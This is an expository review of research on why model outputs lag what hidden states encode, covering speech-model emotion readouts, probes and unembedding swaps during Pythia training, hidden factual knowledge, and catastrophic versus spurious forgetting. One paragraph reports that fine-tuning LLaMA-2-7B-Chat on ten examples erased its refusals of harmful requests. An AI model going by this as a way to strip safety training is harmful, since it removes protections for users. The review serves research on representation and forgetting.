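*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) measured losses at the output head and at the choice of answer in the same models. Speech language models take audio as input and answer in text. The researchers played recordings of actors to five of these models and asked whether the speaker was happy, sad, angry or neutral. They used 4,900 clips from 91 speakers in the CREMA-D collection and 10,073 clips from 10 speakers in VESUS. The models answered with a letter from A to D, and the researchers rotated which emotion each letter stood for across four versions of the prompt.

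For each answer, they compared four accuracies:

- A_gen is the accuracy of the answer that the model wrote.
- A_opt is the accuracy of choosing the letter with the highest score among the four.
- A_aff is the accuracy of a new linear classifier fitted to the differences between those four scores.
- A_state is the accuracy of a new linear classifier fitted to the whole hidden state from which the model computed the scores.

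They tested both new classifiers on speakers who were absent from the training data. The total gap then splits exactly:

A_state − A_gen = (A_opt − A_gen) + (A_aff − A_opt) + (A_state − A_aff)

The first bracket covers problems such as answers in the wrong format, and it was practically zero throughout. The second is the decision-rule gap, the accuracy that a better rule could recover from the existing scores. The third, the readout-coverage gap, is the further accuracy available from the hidden state. These are the results for CREMA-D:

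| Model | Written answer | New rule on the scores | New head on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.9% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Qwen2-Audio lost most at the threshold, since a better rule on its existing scores would recover 20 of the missing 26 points. Phi-4-MM lost most in the readout. The best linear rule on its scores reached only 35% accuracy, while a new head on the hidden state reached 72%. Across all ten combinations of model and collection, written answers averaged 47.4% and new heads 75.2%. The decision rule accounts for about 10 points of that 27.8-point difference and the readout for about 18.

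Part of the decision-rule gap came from a plain preference for certain options. Peng and Nuchged estimated the average probability p̂ₖ that a model gave to option k over a batch of unlabelled clips, then added this offset to the option's score:

bₖ = −log p̂ₖ + (1/4) Σⱼ log p̂ⱼ

If a model gave one option an average probability of 40% and the other three 20% each, the correction would lower the first option's score by 0.52 and raise the others by 0.17. The correction improved the written answers in all ten conditions, by 1 to 14 points, and recovered 27% to 87% of the decision-rule gap. It doesn't change the head's weights or the features, but it assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, which was true of these clips.

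The readout-coverage gap is harder to interpret, because one classifier receives three numbers and the other thousands. Replacing the linear rule on the scores with a small neural network did not close the gap, so the gap was not simply due to nonlinear information in the scores that such a network could extract. Peng and Nuchged also looked for emotion information at an intermediate layer, outside the directions that set the four scores according to the final head's weights. They used labelled clips to select three directions orthogonal to the head's rows for all four answer letters. For Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, a classifier on these directions identified emotion in 66.8% of clips from new speakers, compared with 34.2% for the three directions that set the relative scores. The comparison favours the selected directions, because only they were chosen using emotion labels. Loudness and similar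 cues did not account for all of the information, since accuracy was still between 35% and 75% across the ten conditions after the researchers removed everything that 20 acoustic measurements could predict, compared with 25% for guessing.

To find out whether the models used this information, they paired clips in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. At the intermediate layer, they replaced part of one clip's hidden state with the matching part of the other's:

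h̃ = h_r + P_S(h_d − h_r)

Here h_r is the state being edited, h_d is the state from the other clip, and P_S picks out the component in a chosen set of four directions. After the edit, the model continues and writes its answer. The edit has to come before the last layer, because at the last layer a component orthogonal to the head's rows cannot change the four scores.

In all ten conditions, replacing the component along the head's own directions changed the answer more often than replacing four random directions, by 2 to 36 percentage points. Replacing the label-selected directions outside the readout had a detectable effect in only five conditions, and the effect never exceeded about 2 points. It significantly increased switches to the other clip's emotion in only one condition, Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, by about 1 point.

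That one condition resembles head (0.4, 1). When Peng and Nuchged repeated the edit at eight depths, the effect of the outside directions peaked at layer 20 of 32. There the edit moved the scores towards the other clip's emotion by an average of 0.19 more than a random edit did, but this was usually too little to change which option came first. The information reached the scores, but something else outweighed it. In the remaining conditions, the small effects suggest that the models made little use of the selected directions. They could still have used emotion information spread over more than four directions or combined nonlinearly, which this edit would have missed. Four of the five models build on language models from the Qwen family, so the balance between the two gaps may differ in models built on other families.

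## Whether language models encode more than their unembedding expresses

The speech models chose an emotion by comparing four rows of their unembedding, one for each answer letter. A whole unembedding has a row for every token. Pythia-1B's has 50,304 rows of 2,048 weights each, about 103 million weights in total.

In a head with so many rows, the differences between rows can span all 2,048 dimensions of the hidden state. When they do, anyone with the full list of scores can recover the exact state, so the scores carry all the information in it. A model can then encode more than it expresses only if "expresses" means something narrower than the full list, such as the token the model ranks first, or the choice between "is" and "are", which depends on the difference between two rows.

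### Refitting an unembedding, and four ways to read a hidden state

To refit an unembedding, a researcher would freeze the rest of the model and train only the unembedding to minimise the next-token loss. The labels come from ordinary text, and the problem is still convex. Some models use the same matrix for the unembedding and the input embedding, so changing it would also change the hidden states, as training the embeddings did in the random transformers. For these models, the researcher would first have to give the unembedding its own copy of the matrix. Pythia models already use separate matrices.

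At the end of training, a refit on ordinary text would probably gain little, because the old unembedding has already learned from very similar hidden states with the same loss. A refit on text that balances singular and plural subjects might gain more, but part of that gain would come from the data, as with DFR. Four cheaper methods answer different questions:

| What reads the hidden state | What it learned from | Question it answers |
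|---|---|---|
| The model's own unembedding | Next tokens, during training | What does the model express now? |
| The unembedding from another checkpoint | Next tokens, with that checkpoint's states | Would a head from another stage of training express more? |
| A probe | Task labels | Can a linear classifier decode the property? |
| A tuned lens | The model's own final predictions | How much of the final prediction has formed by this layer? |

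Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It passes a middle layer's state through a trained linear map and then through the model's own unembedding. The map is trained to match the model's final output, even when that output is wrong. At the last layer, the best map leaves the state unchanged, so a tuned lens can't show that the last hidden state encodes an answer the model fails to express. It can still show that an earlier layer favoured a different answer, though training pushes its predictions towards the final answer.

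### Subject number early in training

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used the other three methods to follow language models through pretraining. Researchers often date a new ability by when it appears in a model's outputs, but the unembedding is still learning too. The score of token v is h · w_v, where w_v is its row. Between two checkpoints it changes by

Δ(h · w_v) = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

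The three terms are the change in the hidden state, the change in the row, and the two changes acting together, and they can't be separated using the score alone. In one dimension, suppose the state grows from 1 to 2 and the weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The score rises by 0.9, of which 0.1 comes from the state alone, 0.4 from the weight alone, and 0.4 from both together.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher score than "is". The simple version has 320 prompts, built from 20 nouns in singular and plural and eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". A harder version has 2,000 prompts with more varied nouns and verbs. The probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, and He and colleagues tested it on nouns absent from its training data. In Pythia-6.9B, a logistic-regression probe was near its ceiling on the simple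 prompts by step 512 of 143,000, while the model's own choices were at chance. The table gives accuracies for a slightly different linear probe that they fitted to both versions:

| Model and prompts | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own unembedding, step 512 | Best intermediate unembedding, step 512 | Own unembedding, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, simple | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
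| Pythia-6.9B, harder | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B, simple | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, harder | 53% | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |

The harder prompts are better evidence than the simple ones. In the simple prompts, the second noun is always singular, so a probe could succeed by detecting a plural noun anywhere in the prompt. The harder prompts include plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, where this shortcut can give the wrong answer. Probes given only a list of the prompt's words, or random numbers in place of the hidden states, stayed near chance on the simple prompts.

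The 50% in the table is harder to interpret. Half the subjects are singular, so a model that always preferred "is" would score 50%, even if its preference weakened after every plural subject. In that case, only the threshold between the two verbs would be wrong. He and colleagues count only which verb scores higher, so their accuracies don't distinguish this case from one in which the difference between the two verbs' rows doesn't depend on number at all.

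The lead was also short, because the models' own choices had already improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison. It did not appear in every task. When Pythia-6.9B had to choose between "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model's own choices improved together. Between steps 512 and 2,000, the probe went from 63% to 85% and the model's own choices from 48% to 90%.

### Swapping in a later unembedding

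A swap keeps the hidden states fixed and replaces the unembedding with one from another checkpoint. On the simple prompts, Pythia-1B's states from step 1,000 gave 80.0% accuracy with their own unembedding and 92.5% with the final one. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final unembedding to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain from the swap is therefore less direct evidence than it seems that the unembedding lagged behind the features.

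A rotation preserves the angles between the final unembedding's rows, so the improvement must come from where the rows point in the space of hidden states, not from how they relate to each other. The improvement may still be real, because both checkpoints belong to one training run, and a rotation that fits 50,304 rows need not preserve the one difference that separates "is" from "are". Swap accuracy also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Just before the unembedding, the model multiplies each feature by a learned gain. Doubling a feature's gain and halving its unembedding weights (with a matching change to a constant term) leaves every output the same but can change the result of a swap.

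On Wikipedia text in nine languages, He and colleagues found that swapping in the step-1,000 unembedding lowered Pythia-1B's next-token loss by 1.50 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) on states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats on states from step 512. Only 2.3% of this text was English, although Pythia trained mostly on English. On English alone, the same swap raised the loss on the step-256 states by 0.73 nats, and the best swap lowered it by just 0.05. The unembedding's large early lag is therefore mainly in languages that were rare in training, possibly because the rows for their tokens had received few useful updates.

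From step 1,000 onwards, predictions in each language were best with the unembedding from the same checkpoint as the states or from the next one, and using the next one never improved them by more than 0.11 nats. He and colleagues therefore describe the lag as occurring mostly early in training.

They also looked for the directions that carry the choice of verb. They approximated each row of the unembedding at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few directions from a shared dictionary of 24,576. The approximated final unembedding gave 90.0% accuracy when applied to the step-1,000 states. Removing the eight most important directions reduced accuracy to 48.7%, while keeping only those eight gave 93.8%.

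In a separate test, they erased the same eight directions from the hidden states but kept the step-1,000 model's own unembedding. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 50.0%, although the edit removed at most 1% of the states' length. Because this test kept the original unembedding, it shows that by step 1,000 the model's own choices already depended on directions that the final unembedding would use.

### Changing how fast the unembedding learns

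Using the dictionary, He and colleagues also found that the unembedding reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training, in all three Pythia models they studied. Its rows began to reflect word meaning at about the same time. In Pythia-160M, a linear classifier on the rows could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000.

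To test whether the unembedding's learning speed affects the lag, they trained small models with 31 million weights from the same starting point and on the same text in the same order. Three of the runs differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. The probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token would belong to, and they compared it with the class of the model's own top token.

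| Learning rate of the unembedding | Step at which the median direction peaked | Own output caught up with the probe by | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 | Step 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | Step 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | 32 | Step 1,024 | 3.37 |

The early gap was larger when the unembedding learned more slowly. In the slowest run, states from step 256 did best with the unembedding from step 512, which lowered their loss by 0.91 nats. This gain remained after the rotation that had removed the gain for verbs. In the fastest run, each checkpoint did best with its own unembedding. After 0.27 billion training tokens, the fastest run's loss was 2.08 nats below the slowest run's, but by the end the difference had almost disappeared. A researcher who compared the runs at that early point could mistake a faster-learning unembedding for a better model.

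These runs show that the head's learning rate affects the timing of the lag, but they do not isolate the head's effect, because its weights affect the gradients that reach the earlier layers. The hidden states therefore also differed between runs. He and colleagues trained only one model per setting, all of the same small size. The unembedding held about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

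### Gaps that last

Some gaps were still there at the end of Pythia-6.9B's training:

| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, final | Own unembedding, final | Best intermediate unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The author that admires the senators" (likes / like) | 73% | 100% | 75% | 79% |
| "The author that the senators admire" (likes / like) | 73% | 100% | 91% | 93% |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 86% | 100% | 63% | 82% |
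| Which of two numbers is smaller | 86% | 100% | 45% | 66% |
| Whether "x is greater than y" is true | 89% | 99% | 51% | 66% |

The number tasks are weak evidence of unexpressed knowledge. A probe reached 86% to 89% before any training, probably by learning a value for each number from the token itself. The test pairs were new combinations of numbers the probe had already seen. He et al. therefore say these results don't show that the model encodes the comparison.

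The relative clauses are better evidence, although 73% at step 0 is also well above chance. The answer verbs can't fully explain the gap, because both kinds of clause use the same verbs, yet the gap is larger for the first kind. No unembedding from the intermediate checkpoints closed the gap. A newly fitted unembedding still might, since the checkpoints contain only the heads that training produced.

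Even 75% on a choice between two verbs is weak evidence of what the model would write. For the first kind of clause, the correct verb never ranked first among all tokens. He and colleagues list the two-word format among their limits, along with widely spaced checkpoints and linear probes applied only to the last hidden state before the answer. They measured when a distinction becomes usable in a forced choice, not when a general ability appears.

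### Recognising an answer and producing it

Studies of fully trained models have looked for larger gaps, mostly in factual knowledge. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with and without training to follow instructions, on ten datasets. They let each model answer freely, marked the answers right or wrong, and fitted linear probes to predict from a hidden state whether an answer was right.

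The position of the hidden state mattered a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most informative one was at "Hartford" and not at the end of the text. The table compares probes at that position with the best of six scores that need no training, such as the lowest score of any answer token or the model's own estimate that its answer is true. The figures are AUCs, so guessing scores 0.5:

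| Model and dataset | Best untrained score | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, pronouns (Winobias) | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pronouns (Winobias) | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The comparison favours the probes, because only they were trained on answers labelled as correct or incorrect. It would have been fairer to compare them with a decoder trained on the models' token scores. When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on datasets it had not been trained on, it rarely did better than the scores that needed no training, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that the models have no single, general signal for truth.

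Predicting that an answer is wrong is also easier than identifying the right one. To test whether the probe could do the harder task, they sampled 30 answers to each question and had it choose one. This improved accuracy on all three datasets. The gain was minimal on questions the model usually got right, but it reached 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model usually gave the same wrong answer, switched between two answers or gave many different ones. Those groups are partly defined by the model's failures, so a method that picks the most frequent answer must do badly in some of them, which makes the improvement across whole datasets safer evidence.

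This is still not evidence against the unembedding. The state at "Hartford" exists only after the model has generated that word, which the unembedding computed from the state one position earlier. The probe therefore evaluates an answer already in the text rather than producing one. People often recognise a name they could not recall, and the two tasks may differ for a model in a similar way. The best probes also tended to read middle or late layers, so the layers after them might have lost the information before it reached the unembedding.

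Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more formal in *Inside-Out*. They defined a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on a single generated answer and applied it to both a model's internal states and its outputs. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal measure exceeds the external one. They consistently found hidden knowledge in the models they studied, though the amount varied.

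In an extreme case, a model encoded an answer perfectly by the internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. Orgad and colleagues' probe could not recover such an answer, because it can only choose among the answers that the model produces. An answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each sample would appear in a set of 1,000 samples less than 10% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues point out that this limits how much sampling more answers can help with factual questions.

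### A ratio of used to available information

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, propose a single number for the gap. Let V be the right answer, H the last hidden state and Y the candidate answer with the highest score. Their routing efficiency is

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

The numerator is what they call used information, and the denominator is available information. Since the model computes Y from H, the ratio lies between 0 and 1. It measures how much of the available information the output expresses, not how much the model relies on that information. It counts information lost at the threshold as unused.

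Their test prompts give a key a value, such as "KEY1 = [apple]", then add filler text and a second key with another value, and finally ask for the first key's value. The filler repeats the wrong value 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B scored the right answer highest among the candidates in 25.5% of prompts. In the prompts where the model chose a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the last hidden state found the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing among the roughly 50 equally likely candidates. The same kind of probe on a middle layer found it only 8.3% of the time, so the probe did not simply learn the task from its labels.

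To turn accuracy into information, Karim and colleagues use Fano's inequality. With M equally likely answers and an error rate ε,

I(V; Y) ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong. With M = 50 and ε = 0.745, the model's choices carry at least 0.45 nats. Putting the probe's 73.9% into the same formula gives 2.32 nats. Dividing one by the other suggests an efficiency of about 19%, but this figure is neither an estimate of η nor a bound on it, for several reasons.

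Showing that η is low requires an upper bound on the used information, but Fano's inequality gives a lower bound. Low accuracy doesn't provide an upper bound either. A model that always answered with the candidate listed after the correct one would be wrong every time, yet its answers would carry the full log 50 = 3.91 nats, because anyone who knew the pattern could recover the correct answers. Qwen's wrong answers probably carry much less, since many of them may repeat the competing value. Establishing this would require counting how often each wrong answer occurs with each correct one.

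The two figures also describe different prompts, since the 0.45 covers all of them and the 2.32 covers only those where the model output a wrong candidate. The right answers may no longer be equally common in that subset. Karim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the second figure a proxy, not a formal bound. Their results do allow a valid bound. The model output a wrong candidate on about 51% of all prompts, so even if the probe had failed on every other prompt, it would have been right on about 38% of the total. Leaving sampling error aside, Fano's inequality then gives at least 0.83 nats of available information.

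They also prove that

I(V; H) − I(V; Y) ≥ I(V; f(H)) − I(V; Y)

for any probe f. A probe that carries more information than the model's choices therefore certifies a gap, without anyone having to measure I(V; H). The proof is sound, but applying it requires the actual value of I(V; Y), or an upper limit on it. That 0.83 exceeds 0.45 is not enough, because both are lower limits.

A deeper problem with the ratio is that its denominator, I(V; H), is the full 3.91 nats for any network that gives every prompt a different hidden state, trained or not. This follows from Pimentel and colleagues' argument about BERT. The ratio is therefore I(V; Y) divided by a constant, and it measures nothing about the hidden states. It becomes informative only if usable information replaces I(V; H).

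The probe's 73.9% is good evidence that the last hidden state often encodes the right answer linearly when the model gives a wrong one. It does not establish that the unembedding causes the error, and the interventions mostly implicate earlier layers. Karim and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on pairs of prompts that differed only in their filler, and copied the output of single components from the easy version into the hard one. Copying the output of one late attention layer restored 18% of the right answer's lost advantage over its competitor. Copying the last feed-forward layer's output put the right answer further behind. They infer that late feed-forward layers corrupt the answer, but the second result shows only that the last feed-forward layer's output on the easy prompt helped the right answer less than its output on the hard one did.

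Karim and colleagues also restated the right value every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The unembedding was the same in both conditions, so it could express the answer when the earlier layers supplied a suitable state. They describe controls that restate the wrong value or something irrelevant, but report no results for them, so some of the improvement might come from the repeated format.

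## Whether further training erases features or only misaligns the head

A network that learns something new often loses an old skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The new training may have destroyed the features the skill needed, or it may have changed them so that the old head no longer maps them to the right outputs. Fitting a new head to the features after the new training can help tell these apart, but only if someone also fits one to the features from before it.

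### Comparing heads before and after

If new training only shuffled the order of the features, each weight in the old head would multiply the wrong feature and the head's accuracy would collapse, but a new head would do as well as before. Any invertible linear change from h to Mh can have the same effect, because if the old head has weights W, a new head with weights WM⁻¹ gives exactly the old scores.

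The diagnostic uses four accuracies on unseen examples of the old task. Let O be the accuracy of the old head and N that of a new head. The researcher fits one new head to the features from before the new training and another to those from after it, using the same examples, penalty and optimiser. The total loss then splits exactly:

O_before − O_after = (N_before − N_after) + [(N_after − O_after) − (N_before − O_before)]

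The first term is lost decodability. The second is misalignment, the amount by which the old head has fallen further behind a new one. Here are some invented figures for a network that learned to recognise four kinds of tree and then trained on seashells:

| Head | Before shells | After shells |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 50% |
| New | 92% | 84% |

The old head lost 40 points. Decodability accounts for 8 of them (92 − 84) and misalignment for the other 32 (34 − 2).

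When each task has its own head, training on shells doesn't change the tree head, so the whole loss comes from changes in the features, even though "misalignment" may suggest that the head moved. When all tasks share one head, new training can also lower the scores of the old classes until the network never predicts them, so a fair comparison limits both heads to the same classes.

### Small losses under a new head

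Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, applied this comparison to networks that learn a series of tasks, with a separate head for each. They call the drop in the new head's accuracy representation forgetting. Several of their tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, which they divided into tasks. The table shows accuracy on the first task when the networks trained on later tasks with no protection against forgetting:

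| First task, then later training | Old head, before | Old head, after | New head, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-10, then the other half | 85% | 63.6% | 80.1% |
| Ten classes of CIFAR-100, then the other 90 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet, then bird species | 71.6% | 50.9% | 64.5% |

For CIFAR-10, they also fitted a new head before the second task, and it scored 85.8%. So of the roughly 21 points that the old head lost, 5.7 came from lost decodability and the rest from misalignment. The loss was concentrated in the later layers, and probes on the two earliest blocks improved slightly.

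New heads also narrowed the differences between training methods, as they had for Group DRO and ERM. After training on birds, Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's old outputs, was 12.7 points ahead of ordinary training on ImageNet with the old head, but only 2.7 points ahead with a new one. Davari and colleagues conclude that forgetting in the features is often much milder than the outputs suggest.

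### How much of the score survived from the old task

A high score from a retrained head after forgetting shows that the features still separate the old classes. But part of that score may come from the old-task labels used to retrain the head and from features learned in other training.

In Davari and colleagues' online version of the ten-task test, where the network sees each batch of images once, the network scored only 18.6% on the first task straight after learning it. Nine tasks later, a new head scored 39.8% on that task. A new head can't recover a skill that the network never showed, so the extra accuracy must have come from the labels used to train the head, from features that the later tasks taught, or from both.

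In an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) fitted a linear model to the activations throughout a network after it had forgotten its first task. For two types of network, the linear model came within about a percentage point of the original accuracy. As a baseline, they applied the same method to networks with random weights, which scored between 42% and 54%, compared with 20% for guessing among five classes. The old heads scored between 48% and 59% after forgetting, so a new head trained with labels on random features got most of the way to that accuracy.

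The main challenge to Davari and colleagues comes from Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They argue that a loss should be compared with what the network gained by training on the task:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy now) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

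In the tree example, suppose a new head on the features from before any training on trees would have scored 82%. Training on trees then raised the new head's accuracy by 10 points, and training on shells removed 8 of them, so relative forgetting is 80%. At the output, accuracy rose from 25% (a random head choosing among four trees) to 90% and then fell by 40 points, so relative forgetting is 62%. Relative forgetting is therefore greater in the features than at the output, although the absolute loss is only a fifth as large.

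Hess and colleagues trained networks on 19 tasks in sequence, each with five classes from a subset of ImageNet. The features lost nearly everything they had gained from each task, much as the outputs did, except for the first few tasks. To explain the exceptions, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end, new heads for the missing task did almost as well on this network as on the one that had trained on that task. Most of what seemed to survive from the early tasks could therefore also be learned from the other tasks.

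Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and saw accuracy on the first task fall from 54.8% to zero. A new head trained on the frozen backbone scored 41.5%, and they conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of access. But zero is below the 10% expected from guessing among the task's ten classes, which suggests that a shared head was always choosing newer classes. Probes on the first block of layers reached 66.9%, well above the network's original score, so this accuracy can't all be recovered performance. The paper has no baseline from a network that never trained on the first task, so we can't tell how much of the 41.5% comes from features learned on that task.

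Machine unlearning aims to make a network forget chosen data. Researchers judge the result by comparing it with a network retrained from scratch without that data. Using new heads on CIFAR-10, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that low output accuracy on a "forgotten" class does not mean the features behave like those of the retrained network.

### Spurious forgetting in language models

Facts about individuals are a stricter test than image classes, because a model can't infer one person's birthday from another's. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

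To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100% when they did this within those first 150 steps, and to 96% when they did it at the end of the new training. The fine-tuning data did not contain the tested answers, so the model must have retained them. They attribute the original drop to lost "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task, and call such a drop "spurious forgetting".

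They found something similar with safety training. Fine-tuning on ten examples reduced LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's safety score, the share of harmful requests that don't get a harmful answer, from 100% to zero. Fine-tuning on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of retention than the biography results, since a model could learn a general habit of refusing from the ten examples.

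The recovery step in the biography experiment changed every layer, however, so the result doesn't show that the last hidden state still encoded the answers or that a new head could have read them. Zheng and colleagues' analysis of the weights points to the bottom layers, including the input embeddings. Freezing those layers during the new training raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) claims that fine-tuning the output layers alone is enough for recovery, but Zheng and colleagues' experiments give little support for that.

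Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced one form of spurious forgetting to a specific change in the hidden states. They taught a transformer two sets of biographies, A and B. A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned with no further training on A, and then slowly declined.

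During the collapse, the hidden states for A's facts all moved in roughly the same direction. If every state h becomes h + s, the scores become Wh + Ws, so every fact's scores change by the same amount, Ws, which here favoured the answers in B's half. This is the misplaced threshold problem again, with thousands of possible answers instead of two classes. Palit and colleagues averaged the change in scores over all old facts of one kind, such as hometowns, and subtracted it. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. A single average can't contain each person's hometown, so this result avoids the concern that the repair taught the model the answers.

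Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, by removing the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Because the edit doesn't train on any old facts, the recovery is strong evidence that the model had kept them, though they tried the edit on only one pretrained model.

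### Fast misalignment and slow erosion

Whether the features survive also depends on how long the new training lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can be written in several equivalent forms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those forms. The models soon stopped producing the deleted forms, but their hidden states still represented a deleted form and its permitted synonym almost identically. The models could still use deleted forms in a prompt to predict what came next.

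Both abilities faded only after orders of magnitude more steps. Luo and colleagues found that the time until the models stop producing the deleted forms is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the features decay is inversely proportional to its square, so halving the learning rate would double the first and quadruple the second. They attribute the decay to random drift from accumulated noise in the weight updates. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed the same two stages.

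Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found that a small store keeps old classes linearly separable, but the network's own head classifies them well only with a far larger store. They attribute this to neural collapse, which bunches the few stored examples so tightly that many different heads classify them all correctly, though most of those heads do poorly on unseen examples.

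Lanzillotta and colleagues also report almost no loss of separability in pretrained networks. But they measure loss relative to the accuracy just after training on each task, so Hess and colleagues' objection applies. If pretraining had already made the classes separable, the network could lose everything it learned from the task and accuracy would still stay flat.

### Why a random head can damage good features

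Adapting a pretrained network usually means attaching a head with random weights and training the head and the rest of the network together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can damage good features.

In a toy example with two inputs, the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced a single feature, h = x₁ + x₂, which the head multiplies by a number v. In all the new training examples, x₂ is zero. If only the head is trained, v converges to 1 and the output is correct for every input.

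Now suppose v starts at zero and training updates the feature as well, in very small steps. The head is wrong at first, so training changes both v and the feature's weight on x₁. The weight on x₂ gets no gradient, because x₂ is always zero. Training ends with h = 1.27x₁ + x₂ and v = 0.79. The output is then x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits every training example but is 21% too low whenever x₁ is zero. No new head can fix this, because no multiple of the distorted feature equals x₁ + x₂. If v had started at 1, there would have been no error, and neither v nor the feature would have changed.

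Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks and recommend fitting the head first, then training the whole network from there. They tested this on six datasets, with ten further test sets of less familiar data, such as photographs for a network trained on sketches. These are the average accuracies:

| Training | Familiar data | Less familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
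| Whole network, starting from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On a dataset of animal photographs, fitting the head first also reduced the average distance the features moved by a factor of about 17. However, in experiments with small two-layer networks, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) finds about as much distortion with this method as with ordinary fine-tuning. That paper measures distortion by refitting the output weights for the old task, which is closer to the before-and-after diagnostic than measuring how far the features moved.

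To learn what the features encoded after a skill was lost, the researcher has to keep the backbone frozen and train only the reinitialised head. If the whole network is trained instead, the skill may return because the backbone relearned it, or fail to return because the random head damaged features that were still usable when training began.
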